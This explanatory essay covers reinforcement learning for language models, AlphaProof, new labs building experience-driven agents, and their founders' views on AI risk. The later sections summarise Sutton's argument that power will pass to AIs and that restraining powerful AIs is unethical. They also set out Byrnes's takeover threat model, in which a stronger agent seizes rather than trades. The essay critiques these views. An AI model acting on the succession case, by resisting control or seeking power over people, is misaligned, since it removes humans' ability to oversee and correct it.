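AlphaProof avoids that last difficulty by writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an agent inspired by AlphaZero. Its network has 3 billion parameters and, according to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), produces a suggested next step and an estimate of how promising the current position is. That estimate is a value function, which R1 lacks. AlphaProof also searches over possible steps, as AlphaZero searched over moves.

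Few people write mathematics in Lean, so the team needed another source of problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into formal statements. One problem can have many translations, and Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) reports a final total of 80 million statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, so a mistranslation that made a statement false could still provide practice. Training made the system more likely to choose steps that had led to a verified proof, which helped it with harder statements.

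For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after it had seen the question. It generated millions of variants of the problem, learned from the ones it could solve, and continued until it solved the original. If the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, easier variants might ask for divisibility by 2 only, or for a proof that covers only even n. A learner that always fails on the original gets no useful signal from it, just as R1 learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers, but it can learn from the variants it solves.

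AlphaProof proved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Comparing their score with the contestants' favors the programs, which took up to three days on some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. People also translated the questions into formal language by hand. When a question asked for an answer as well as a proof, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, as a reader of the paper pointed out in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a forum thread opened by Eric Wieser, one of the paper's authors.

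The system's weights do change in response to the task in front of it, and another reader in the thread called the technique a step towards continuous learning. But it takes an enormous amount of computation. *NanoProof* (2026) puts it at 500 days of work by one of Google's specialised chips for each problem, after 80,000 chip-days of ordinary reinforcement learning. The system also adapts to one problem with a definite end, whereas an assistant learning about a user would have to keep what it learned while the user's needs changed.

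### Does the training add anything new?

R1's improvement on AIME could mean that it learned to solve problems the pretrained model could not, or that it now reliably solves problems the pretrained model solved only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving a model many attempts at each problem, both before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, a measure known as pass@k.

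If a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, it solves about five of them with one attempt each and almost all of them with 128, since the chance of failing 128 times in a row is about 0.1%. If fine-tuning produces a model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, the new model solves about twelve times as many on the first attempt but fewer after 128.

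Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on olympiad-level mathematics and tested it on similar problems it had not seen. After 450 updates, its score with one attempt had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, but its score with 256 attempts had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. Another 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 AIME questions before fine-tuning and 19 afterwards, all among the original 23.

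To check that the pretrained models weren't just guessing, they also read the reasoning for the hardest questions the models had solved, and found at least one sound solution to most of them. In one example, a pretrained model calculated that a negative number of people owned four items, rejected that result as impossible, and reworked the problem until it reached the right answer. So rechecking, which DeepSeek saw increase during training, can occur before any reinforcement learning.

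Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but does not enable it to reach new ones. They argue that this is because a language model has a vast number of possible outputs, and most answers that depart from what it learned in pretraining are nonsense and earn no reward. Game programs have far fewer options and can explore from scratch. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero that found ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps than the best human methods.

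The paper's data show a less uniform effect than this conclusion suggests. On an easier mathematics benchmark, models trained with six different reinforcement learning algorithms all scored slightly higher than the pretrained model, even at 256 attempts. The paper tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the experiment above used only 450 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

Several later studies disagree with them. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 updates on a wide mix of tasks. It beat the starting model when both were allowed many attempts at each problem, and it solved some problems that the starting model never did. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the fine-tuned models then stayed ahead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning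 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a deliberate order can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

The clearest counterexample comes from Yiyou Sun and colleagues, who built families of programming problems that the original models failed on every attempt. They first gave partial credit for wrong answers, to give the algorithm differences to learn from. Under the full reward, the models made almost no progress for a long time, and then their accuracy rose sharply, to nearly perfect on some families. The models were much worse at transferring what they had learned to problems that needed a different kind of idea.

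Short training on a fixed set of problems therefore seems mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, but reinforcement learning in general is not limited to this. Making a rare success common can also put new problems within a model's reach. Suppose a proof needs two ideas, each of which a model has once in 1,000 attempts. It will find the proof about once in a million attempts. If training on simpler problems makes the first idea come up half the time, the odds improve to one in 2,000. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play through a long series of such improvements, against opponents that improved as it did.

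Yue and colleagues point out that the training they studied gives a model a single turn, in which it writes an answer and receives a score. They suggest agents that instead act repeatedly in an environment and learn from what happens, and they cite Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" as describing this approach.

### How the training differs from a stream

**Length of task.** For each task, R1 only read a question, wrote an answer of up to 32,768 tokens, and received a score. It could not use a calculator or a search engine. By 2026 leading models worked in environments that responded to each action. GPT-6 Astra, for example, took about 40 minutes per task on the computer-use test described earlier. A six-month coaching plan is still about 6,500 times as long.

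GRPO depends on resets because it scores each attempt by comparing it with others that started from the same place. With 16 attempts at a 40-minute task, one comparison takes nearly 11 hours of agent time, but a company can run the attempts in parallel to finish sooner. A health assistant can't advise the same person 16 times from the same starting point. Comparing 16 similar users would help a little, but it would mix the effects of the advice with differences between the people, and would still take months.

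With a value function, an agent doesn't need repeated attempts at the same task, because it can compare a single attempt with its own expectations. AlphaProof shows that a value function can work with a language model, though in a setting where the system can undo any step. A long stream of everyday experience would be much harder to evaluate.

DeepSeek trained R1, froze its weights and released it. Two other systems come closer to learning while in use. AlphaProof kept training during the contest, and Cursor retrains its coding model about every five hours on its users' reactions. Both still learn in separate rounds. A model that updated itself continually would make far more updates than the 10,400 R1-Zero made in training, and loss of plasticity could set in.

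**Source of the reward.** R1 earned rewards for mathematics answers that matched a reference answer and for programs that passed tests. AlphaProof earned them for proofs that passed Lean's checks. Test results and Lean checks are grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's sense, because they measure what happens when a program runs or a proof is checked. A match with a reference answer is closer to human data. Cursor users' reactions come from real use, but they measure whether a programmer keeps an edit, not whether the software works a year later. Reliable rewards for advice, writing and management remain scarce.

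People chose the problems R1 trained on, which included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. AlphaProof also started from problems people had written, but it generated its own variants. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes how Dong and Ma went further by pairing a theorem prover with a second program that invents statements the prover can only just prove. This is the nearest equivalent in mathematics to playing against an opponent of equal strength. It works because Lean can check proofs of invented statements as well as human-written ones. A program could invent business problems just as easily, but nothing could check the solutions.

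By late 2026, tasks had become much longer and more interactive, some developers were retraining models on data from real use within hours, and mathematical systems could generate their own practice problems. Two gaps with lifelong learning had narrowed much less. The leading general models still did not store in their weights what they learned from individual users, and nobody had shown a language model learning from rewards that arrive months after the action.

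### Is mathematics a special case?

AlphaProof illustrates Sutton's remark to Patel that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the world. Once it picks a step, Lean's rules determine the new position, and it can take the step back and try another. It never has to learn how Lean behaves by observing it. By contrast, an agent can't search through a set of rules to work out whether a customer will answer an email on a Friday afternoon.

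Programming is a partial exception. Running a program is computation, but a programmer also has to learn how an unfamiliar library behaves or what a client meant by a vague request. Using a computer is even less like mathematics, since an agent must discover what happens when it clicks a button on an unfamiliar website. Success on such tasks counts against the strongest version of Sutton's argument, that reinforcement learning on language models works only where there is nothing empirical to learn. But a developer can copy a website into a test environment and restart it thousands of times, which isn't possible with a client.

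DeepSeek expects the method to carry over to any task whose results a program can reliably evaluate, however hard the task is for people. The method needs hard problems, a reliable check and enough computing power. On this view, closing the gap means building longer tasks and many more environments. The most ambitious hope is that a model trained in thousands of different environments would learn a general skill for working out how a new one behaves. It could then adapt to an unfamiliar office within its context window, so frozen weights would be much less of a handicap.

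Patel's observation that models had progressed from addition to Olympiad problems gives this view some support. The board-game test described earlier is evidence against it. The models tested had already received a good deal of reinforcement learning on other tasks, but most of them had evidently not learned from it how to improve with practice at the game.

The two sides also disagree about how much of a job developers can build into an environment in advance. A developer can simulate accounting software, invoices, late payments and tax rules, but not the particular supplier who always sends two invoices and expects payment on the second, because nobody outside the firm knows about that habit. If a model trained on many simulated firms would notice the pattern after one mistake and write it down, more environments may be enough. If it would take dozens of mistakes, or forget the pattern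 once its notes grew too long, the firm would need an agent that can learn directly from dealing with the supplier.

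## 2026: the companies trying to build agents that learn from experience

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to build the agents they described. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence plans to train agents in simulated worlds. Sutton and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build an agent that learns from whatever happens to it while it runs, and they reject synthetic data. Both companies are young, and the published results behind their plans come from work the founders and their colleagues did elsewhere.

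### Ineffable Intelligence

Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, traced the company's beginnings through British business records. Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set it up in November 2025 and later became an adviser. Silver joined as a director in January 2026, after leaving Google DeepMind. In April he raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, which was Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first large round of funding) to date.

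The investors include Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed, Index Ventures and the British government's Sovereign AI fund. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* calls the investment "the ultimate people bet", and the price seems to rest on Silver's record at DeepMind. In June, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the company had no product.

The company wants to build what Silver calls a superlearner. According to Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence*, this system would discover all its knowledge from its own experience, "from elementary motor skills through to profound intellectual breakthroughs". Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* adds that it would learn in a world built to teach it, without pretraining or imitation. This plan is stricter than the approach in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which allowed language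 models a role.

Little is public about the simulated world itself. Two clues are an engineering vacancy listed in Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* and a deal Stanciuc reported, under which the company will run on Google Cloud with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. An agent that starts from nothing needs an enormous amount of practice, and a simulator lets a company generate that practice with computing power.

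Some of the practice would have to involve other people. The pebble-collecting agent in "Reward is Enough" learns to persuade others only if its world contains others. Programmers could write the simulated people by hand, but they would probably be crude. A language model could play them, but that would reintroduce human data. Or programmers could fill the world with other learning agents, as self-play does. Those agents might develop their own language, and the superlearner would still have to learn human language.

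Kahn reports that six people joined in September 2026 with the title of cofounder. Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt and Junhyuk Oh came from Google DeepMind, Alexandre Laterre from the AI company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham from Flying Fish, one of the first firms to invest. Apps, Czarnecki and Oh had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019.

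AlphaStar is an awkward precedent for learning without human data. It began by imitating recordings of human games, and it was much weaker when its designers left them out. StarCraft players make thousands of small decisions before a game ends, so an agent that acts at random almost never finds a good strategy. Algorithms have improved since then, and DreamerV3 learned to play Minecraft without human examples, with the help of rewards for reaching milestones.

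Investors also appeal to evolution. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues point out that evolution had no existing intelligence to copy and worked only through creatures acting in the world, with survival as the feedback. Karpathy drew the opposite lesson, because evolution took far more trial and error than any company could repeat. Ineffable therefore needs learning algorithms that require much less trial and error than evolution did.

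### A learning rule that people did not write

Oh will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. In October 2025 he, Silver and their DeepMind colleagues published *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* in *Nature*, describing how they had a machine find its own learning rule.

People normally write these rules. In temporal-difference learning, for example, a person decided that the estimate V(s) should move towards r + γV(s′). Oh and colleagues left that decision to a second neural network:

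1. An agent plays part of a game. Its network outputs a policy, estimates of how much reward each action will bring, and two lists of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
2. The second network takes in the agent's outputs, its rewards and the points where episodes ended, working from the last step back to the first. It produces a target for each of the agent's outputs.
3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
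4. After a number of these updates, the system calculates how a small change to the second network would have changed the reward the agent went on to earn. It then adjusts the second network in the direction that would have earned more.

To see how the last step works, suppose the rule had only one adjustable number. If agents that learn with it set to 0.10 end up earning 10 points a game, and agents that learn with it set to 0.11 earn 10.2, the number should go up. The second network has many adjustable numbers, and calculus can be used to work out whether to raise or lower each one, all at once.

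Oh and colleagues ran many agents on 57 Atari games at the same time, so the rule had to work across all of them. The second network received only the agents' outputs and rewards, not the screen, which let the rule be reused on games that look very different. The numbers without an assigned meaning proved useful and often jumped shortly before an important event such as a large reward. The rule also came to correct earlier predictions using later ones, as temporal-difference learning does, although nobody had built this in.

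Agents using the rule scored an average of 13.86 on Atari, leaving out the best and worst quarters of their results. On this scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester. The score beat every earlier method, including MuZero, but the comparison favours the new rule because it had been tuned on the same 57 games. The results on games not used for tuning are more convincing. The rule also beat MuZero on ProcGen, 16 games whose levels a program generates. On NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, it would have come third in a 2021 competition that drew more than 40 teams, without the game-specific knowledge built into the top entries. A version tuned on 103 environments instead of 57 did better still on several unfamiliar tests.

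So a machine can find a better general learning rule than experts have written, at least for games, and training in a wider range of simulated worlds seems to produce a better rule. That would give Ineffable a reason to build many such worlds. But people still chose the rewards and designed the agent's network, and every test took place in an existing game that could be restarted. No test involved learning for a lifetime in a changing world, which is the problem Oak Lab has chosen.

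### Oak Lab and the OaK architecture

On 13 July 2026, Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the games programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Sutton wrote that Keen and Oak Lab both believe intelligence comes from experience a system gains while it is running. He added that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas.

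The name comes from the OaK architecture, step 11 of the Alberta Plan, which Sutton described in more detail in a 2025 talk. OaK stands for "Options and Knowledge". An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop, such as "walk towards the door until you reach it". Knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options. The blogger galtay's notes on the talk list three design goals. The agent should contain nothing specific to a particular world, it should grow from experience while running instead of in a separate training phase, and only its computing resources should limit how sophisticated it becomes.

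Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives five steps by which the agent forms abstractions: it builds a feature, sets a subtask, learns an option, models the option and plans with the model. The Alberta Plan's robot that learns to reach a door goes through all five. It might combine simpler signals, such as a vertical edge, a gap and a handle, into a feature that switches on near doors. Its model predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will gain or lose on the way to a door.

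Setting the subtask needs care, because a robot that wanted only to reach doors might knock people over to get there. Sutton and colleagues had proposed a solution in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which keeps the original reward inside each subtask. Roughly, the robot tries to maximise:

rewards along the way + estimated value of the place where it stops + a bonus if the feature is on there

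Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every second of travel, loses 20 points for bumping into someone, and gets a 30-point bonus for reaching the door. For simplicity, every place has an estimated value of 0. A short route through a crowded kitchen takes 6 seconds and involves one collision, so it scores 30 − 6 − 20 = 4. A quiet route takes 10 seconds and scores 30 − 10 = 20, so the robot learns the quiet route. If the bonus were only 5, the quiet route would score −5 and the robot would do better to stay where it was.

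Options make planning easier. Suppose a trip takes 600 small movements, with four choices for each, so that there are about 10³⁶¹ possible sequences. If the robot has ten options and the trip takes five of them, there are 100,000. A sensible planner wouldn't try every sequence in either case, but the second problem is far easier. The robot can then build new features from old ones, without anyone telling it which abstractions are worth having. For example, "at a door" and "in a corridor" help it to recognise "on the way to the kitchen", which becomes a subtask in turn.

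OaK also gives every weight its own step size, which it adjusts through what Sutton calls online cross-validation. The agent uses each new observation first to test its current weights and then to train them. If several corrections in a row push a weight the same way, it has been moving too slowly and its step size should grow. If they alternate between pushing it up and down, it is mostly following noise and its step size should shrink. Silver's team also had a machine improve how it learns, but they did it beforehand, across many agents, and then fixed the result, whereas an OaK agent would do it throughout its life.

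Much of this is still a plan. According to galtay, Sutton graded the progress on each part. Some parts seemed done, and some would be done if continual deep learning worked. He and his colleagues had tried to make it work with continual backpropagation. For other parts there were "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

### A trillion weights on 20 watts

BetaKit reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. The Stream-X experiments showed that small networks can learn Atari games this way, and a robot that runs for years could not store everything it saw. Oak Lab hopes one day to run a trillion-parameter agent, including its learning and planning, on 20 watts, which The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* compares to the power a human brain uses. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip widely used for AI, draws up to 700 watts.

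A rough calculation suggests the goal is still far away. If each weight takes up one byte, a trillion weights are 8 trillion bits. Moving one bit out of the fast memory on current AI chips takes about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so reading every weight once takes about 32 joules, or 1.6 seconds at 20 watts. A robot that reacted ten times a second would need 320 watts to read its weights, plus more power to calculate and learn.

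Doing without stored data would not solve this problem. Oak Lab would still need hardware that keeps memory much closer to the processors, an agent that uses only a small fraction of its weights at each step, or both. The brain does something like the second, since most of its cells are fairly quiet at any moment. The goal is therefore physically plausible, but it depends on progress in hardware as well as in learning algorithms.

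### Is any simulator big enough?

Sutton and Javed said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that synthetic data is "a big mistake". They argue that no simulator comes close to the complexity of the world, applying the big world hypothesis to simulators as well as agents. Sequoia is also an investor in Ineffable, and one of the podcast's hosts, Sonya Huang, co-wrote its announcement.

An agent that practices in a simulated office acts, observes and receives rewards, so its practice counts as experience under Sutton's definition. The objection is that the agent can learn from the simulator only what the programmers put in or what follows from that. Ineffable promises to do without human data, but it still relies on human knowledge, because people's beliefs about physics, offices or customers go into the simulator's code.

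How much this matters depends on what the agent is supposed to discover. People knew all the rules of Go, yet AlphaGo Zero found strategies they had missed, because nobody had worked out everything the rules imply. Mathematics is similar. Physics is different when the rules themselves are in question. The orbit of Mercury turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, a tiny discrepancy that Einstein's theory later explained. An agent in a simulator that ran on Newton's laws would never see this discrepancy, however long it practised.

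An agent can learn useful skills in a simulator that is wrong in many details. In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, entirely in simulation, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The simulator kept changing the size of the cube, the friction and many other properties, so the network had to learn to adapt to different conditions. With its weights frozen, the network then controlled a real hand, solving 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26.

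Both sides can cite this result. The network controlled a real hand that no simulator had modelled exactly, because it had learned to adjust within its short-term memory, much as a language model adjusts within its context window. But it still failed on most of the hardest cubes, and because its weights were frozen, it could not improve with practice on the real hand.

The big world hypothesis gives good reason to think that an agent trained in simulation must keep learning afterwards, but it does not show that the simulated training was a mistake. A pilot who has trained in a flight simulator still has a lot to learn in the air, but should not skip the simulator. To support the stronger claim, Sutton needs something like his argument about language models, that people who start with the convenient method get locked into it and never build the learner they need. That could happen to Ineffable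 if its agents always did well enough in simulation for the company to put off the harder problem of learning in the real world. But Silver also wants an agent that never stops learning, and nothing in the plan prevents him from letting it learn in the real world.

The alternative is very slow, because a real robot gathers only one day of experience a day. Sutton has suggested that one agent could learn slowly and others could start as copies of it, but the first would still have to learn in real time. The streaming agents that learned Atari games needed the equivalent of about 930 hours of play for each game. A two-year-old child has been awake for something like 9,000 hours and has usually learned to walk and feed itself and begun to talk. Unless Oak Lab's algorithms can learn far more from each hour than the streaming agents did, its first agent will take a very long time to learn.

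## How dangerous the pioneers of reinforcement learning think their agents would be

Sutton and Silver are now trying to build the agents they predicted, and both expect such agents to become more intelligent than people. Sutton thinks most fear of AI is overblown, but Silver has signed a public warning about extinction from AI. Andrew Barto, who supervised Sutton's doctorate, has criticised how companies release AI.

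The pioneers' views are easier to compare if we separate three questions: whether agents that learn from experience would be more capable than today's systems, whether they would be harder to control, and whether losing control would be bad. Someone can expect agents to escape human control and still be optimistic, if they trust what the agents would do.

Even Silver and Sutton's sharpest critic, Byrnes, agrees with them about capability, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he names the AI researcher Yann LeCun as someone else who does. In March 2025, Sutton put the chance of someone creating human-like intelligence at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. Those figures imply that if it hasn't arrived by 2030, it has a one-in-three chance of arriving in the following decade (0.25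 / 0.75). So Sutton's calm doesn't come from thinking the machines are far off.

### Sutton on AI as a successor

At a University of Toronto conference in 2023, Sutton asked whether people should always treat AIs as tools, or sometimes as something closer to citizens. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. He warned that AIs kept in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our "successors". In July of that year he gave a talk in Shanghai called "AI Succession". The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described intelligent machines as humanity's children in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

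Sutton did not want this freedom for every system, and gave self-driving cars as an exception. The exception is large, because the health assistant and language tutor that he and Silver later imagined also do a job for somebody, and the two wanted agents that people can steer. Sutton has not clearly said which agents should serve people and which should be free.

His ethical point also depends on AIs having interests that people could harm, which nobody knows how to test. Even if they have such interests, restraining an agent that already has its own goals is different from choosing its goals before it exists. People did not choose to feel hunger or affection, and few feel enslaved by those feelings.

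When Sutton won the Turing Award in March 2025, he told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line". His greatest fear was that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems. He accepted that people might believe false things chatbots write, but blamed their gullibility. He also said he would not work on military AI. His concerns were about what people do with AI, and he expressed no worry about what an AI might do for reasons of its own.

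In a talk that Byrnes quoted in April 2025, Sutton asked whether AIs were threatening us when "they don't even exist yet", and suggested that people were assuming the worst about a stranger. Byrnes replied that Sutton's own paper with Silver predicts how future agents will behave by reasoning about their algorithms. This is a good reply, because if we can predict from the algorithms that agents will make discoveries, we can also predict something about what they will want. If we can't predict anything from the algorithms, we have no more reason to expect friendly agents than hostile ones.

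### Why Sutton thinks succession is inevitable

Sutton gave Patel a four-part argument in September 2025:

1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

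Sutton concluded that power will pass to AIs, or to people who have used AI to augment themselves. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument and its conclusion, but both men thought the succession could go well or badly.

Without a world government, a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence is unlikely, but countries do sometimes agree to give up a technology. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was relatively easy because manufacturers had substitutes, and there is no obvious substitute for superintelligence. Even if a permanent ban is unlikely, a long delay may still be possible, and thirty extra years could matter a great deal if researchers used them to learn how to make agents safe.

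Sutton's fourth step is also less certain than it sounds. The most intelligent people do not usually end up in charge, because power also comes from money, votes, armies and luck. The comparison between species supports him better, since people decide what happens to chimpanzees. Which comparison fits depends on how far AI gets ahead of us and how much of the world's work it does.

Succession could also take very different forms. In one, people use AI to think better and keep running their own companies and governments. In another, AIs own nearly everything and people live at their mercy. The four steps give no reason to think the second is more likely than the first.

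At the Toronto conference, the Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected to the common assumption that greater intelligence leads to domination. According to Rifat, he said history has virtually no instances of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance. But people hunted the great auk to extinction, and the dodo died out within about a century of sailors reaching its island. Hardly anyone set out to exterminate either bird. The sailors wanted food, and their ships brought rats and pigs that ate the dodo's eggs. Many people who worry about AI expect a similar disaster, in which an AI harms us as a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal.

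### Whether people should welcome it

Sutton also gave Patel reasons to be positive, since something inevitable can still be bad. He said that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that building one would be a triumph of that effort. He also described four great stages of the universe, from dust to stars, then planets, then life, and now designed things. Living things replicate without understanding how they work, he argued, whereas we will understand the intelligence we design and so be able to change it.

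An agent that learns everything from experience fits this description poorly, because its designers would understand the learning algorithm but not necessarily what the agent had learned. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the 2026 podcast about Oak Lab, Sutton said that nobody can say in advance what the right abstractions are, because they depend on the world the agent is in.

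Sutton also thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of their achievements, or see them as alien and be horrified. Seeing them as our offspring would not change what they do. Patel answered that kinship would not be enough to reassure him, since the Nazis were human and we would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

Sutton then said that much depends on how people feel about change. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s should have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. Disliking the present is a reason to want something better, but Sutton's argument does not show that succession would be better.

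His more interesting point is that most people have little control now. They don't decide who has nuclear weapons, and he often feels that they don't control even their own governments. On this view, people would lose much less in an AI takeover than they imagine. But governments need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, which gives citizens some influence even where they can't vote. A government whose AIs did all of this would not need its people in the same way. Losing the little control they have could therefore leave them much worse off.

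Sutton doesn't want people to feel entitled to a future that suits them because humans were here first. He prefers that they work towards goals for their own lives and families, since people who insist on different plans for the whole future will end up in conflict. In the same conversation, he said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this a very important point. That is a problem for succession, because billions of people have not agreed to hand power to AIs, and a laboratory that builds superintelligence changes the future for all of them. Sutton worries about people imposing a plan on the future by restricting AI, but he says less about people imposing one by building it.

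Some critics have accused Sutton of hoping for human extinction. Byrnes quotes his denial that he is "arguing in favor of human extinction" and believes him. Byrnes suggests that Sutton may see extinction as a bad outcome of building superintelligence quickly, but think the alternative would be worse. He considers that view mistaken, but doesn't think it means Sutton wants everyone dead. This explanation also fits what Sutton said in 2026. When a host of the Sequoia podcast asked whether people would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, Sutton said he didn't think that was true at all, and that the world would become more interesting for them.

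People could lose power and still lead interesting lives, so this answer is compatible with succession. But an AI with most of the world's resources would have to want people to have such lives, and Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect that.

### Cooperation or central control

Sutton (2025) treated AI safety as partly a political question in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, a talk at the Upper Bound conference in Edmonton that May. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he described letters to pause AI, limits on its computing power and attempts to align it to people's goals as calls for central control. He said the arguments for them were "eerily similar" to arguments for controlling people through measures such as speech restrictions, tariffs and economic sanctions, and that fear motivated both.

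His alternative is decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. A baker and a farmer, for example, can both gain from exchanging bread and wheat without sharing a purpose or even liking each other. In Shanghai that September, Sutton called such cooperation more sustainable and robust than a common purpose, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles the following February, Sutton (2026) again opposed "centralized control based on fear/safety".

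He has a point about central control, since a single authority that decided who could build powerful AI would itself be very powerful, and nobody would be well placed to correct its mistakes. But he groups limits on computing power with alignment, and the two are very different. Limiting computing power takes one or more governments, whereas a developer can try to align its own agent without anyone's permission.

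Sutton's own theory also makes it hard for developers to avoid influencing an agent's goals, because somebody has to choose the reward, and even the subtasks that an OaK agent sets itself include that reward. A developer who refuses to align an agent to people's goals has still given it a goal, perhaps without thinking much about the consequences.

Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two options. One is to build superintelligence as fast as possible, which may well lead to human extinction, and the other is a permanent worldwide dictatorship that prevents anyone from ever building it. Byrnes calls this an "outrageously false dichotomy", because people could also build superintelligence and try to make it care about them. Byrnes inferred Sutton's view from the talk. Five months later, Sutton sounded less absolute when he told Patel that we should try to make the future good while recognising the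 limits of our control.

Patel had compared designing AIs to raising children. He said parents should not plan for their son to become president, but should give him good enough values to behave well if he does. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said people can still teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton then seemed to accept that teaching general principles makes good outcomes more likely, though he expected the children to develop values that would seem strange to their parents. Teaching general principles is close to what many alignment researchers want, but it leaves open how to teach them to an agent whose only motive is its reward. Sutton and Byrnes still disagree strongly on that technical question.

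### The Europeans in the Americas

Sutton and Byrnes disagree more deeply about whether AIs would keep cooperating once they no longer needed to. Byrnes gives the example of Europeans arriving in the Americas. They could have profited from peaceful trade with the people living there, but they profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Many Native Americans helped the Europeans and made alliances with them, and the Europeans later broke their treaties. Sutton suggests that fear of strangers is a prejudice, but Byrnes argues that Native Americans would have been right to fear the Europeans.

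An agent's incentive to trade peacefully can change as it becomes more powerful. Suppose two neighbours each gain 3 by trading, and either could gain 10 by seizing what the other owns. If they are equally strong, an attacker loses 9 in the fight, leaving a net gain of only 1, so trading is better. If one neighbour becomes so strong that it would lose only 1 in a fight, attacking gives it a net gain of 9. Trade is then no longer in its interest, even though its goals haven't changed.

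Cooperation could still be the better choice if trade brought more each year than a single seizure, or if other powerful neighbours punished an attacker. A country that attacks its trading partners today often faces sanctions from other countries. Cooperation can therefore last between unequal parties if someone else is strong enough to enforce it. It would be much harder to rely on if only other AIs were strong enough to enforce it, since they might have little reason to protect people. Sutton concedes that even people often "suck" at cooperation.

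The analogy has limits. Epidemics killed a very large share of the Native Americans, and the Europeans were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. So the example is evidence about what can happen when one group is much stronger than another and doesn't care about it, but it is little evidence about the effects of greater intelligence. Native Americans also had no influence over what Europeans wanted when they arrived, whereas developers can influence what an AI wants. This difference is Byrnes's reason for working on alignment.

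Byrnes also gives a contrasting example. Working adults could kill their pets, zoo animals and their retired parents, and take what they own. They don't, because they like having them around. He thinks a superintelligence could likewise run the world and still make it pleasant for people, provided it cared about them for their own sake. This is close to the future Sutton says he expects, except that Byrnes thinks somebody has to work out how to bring it about.

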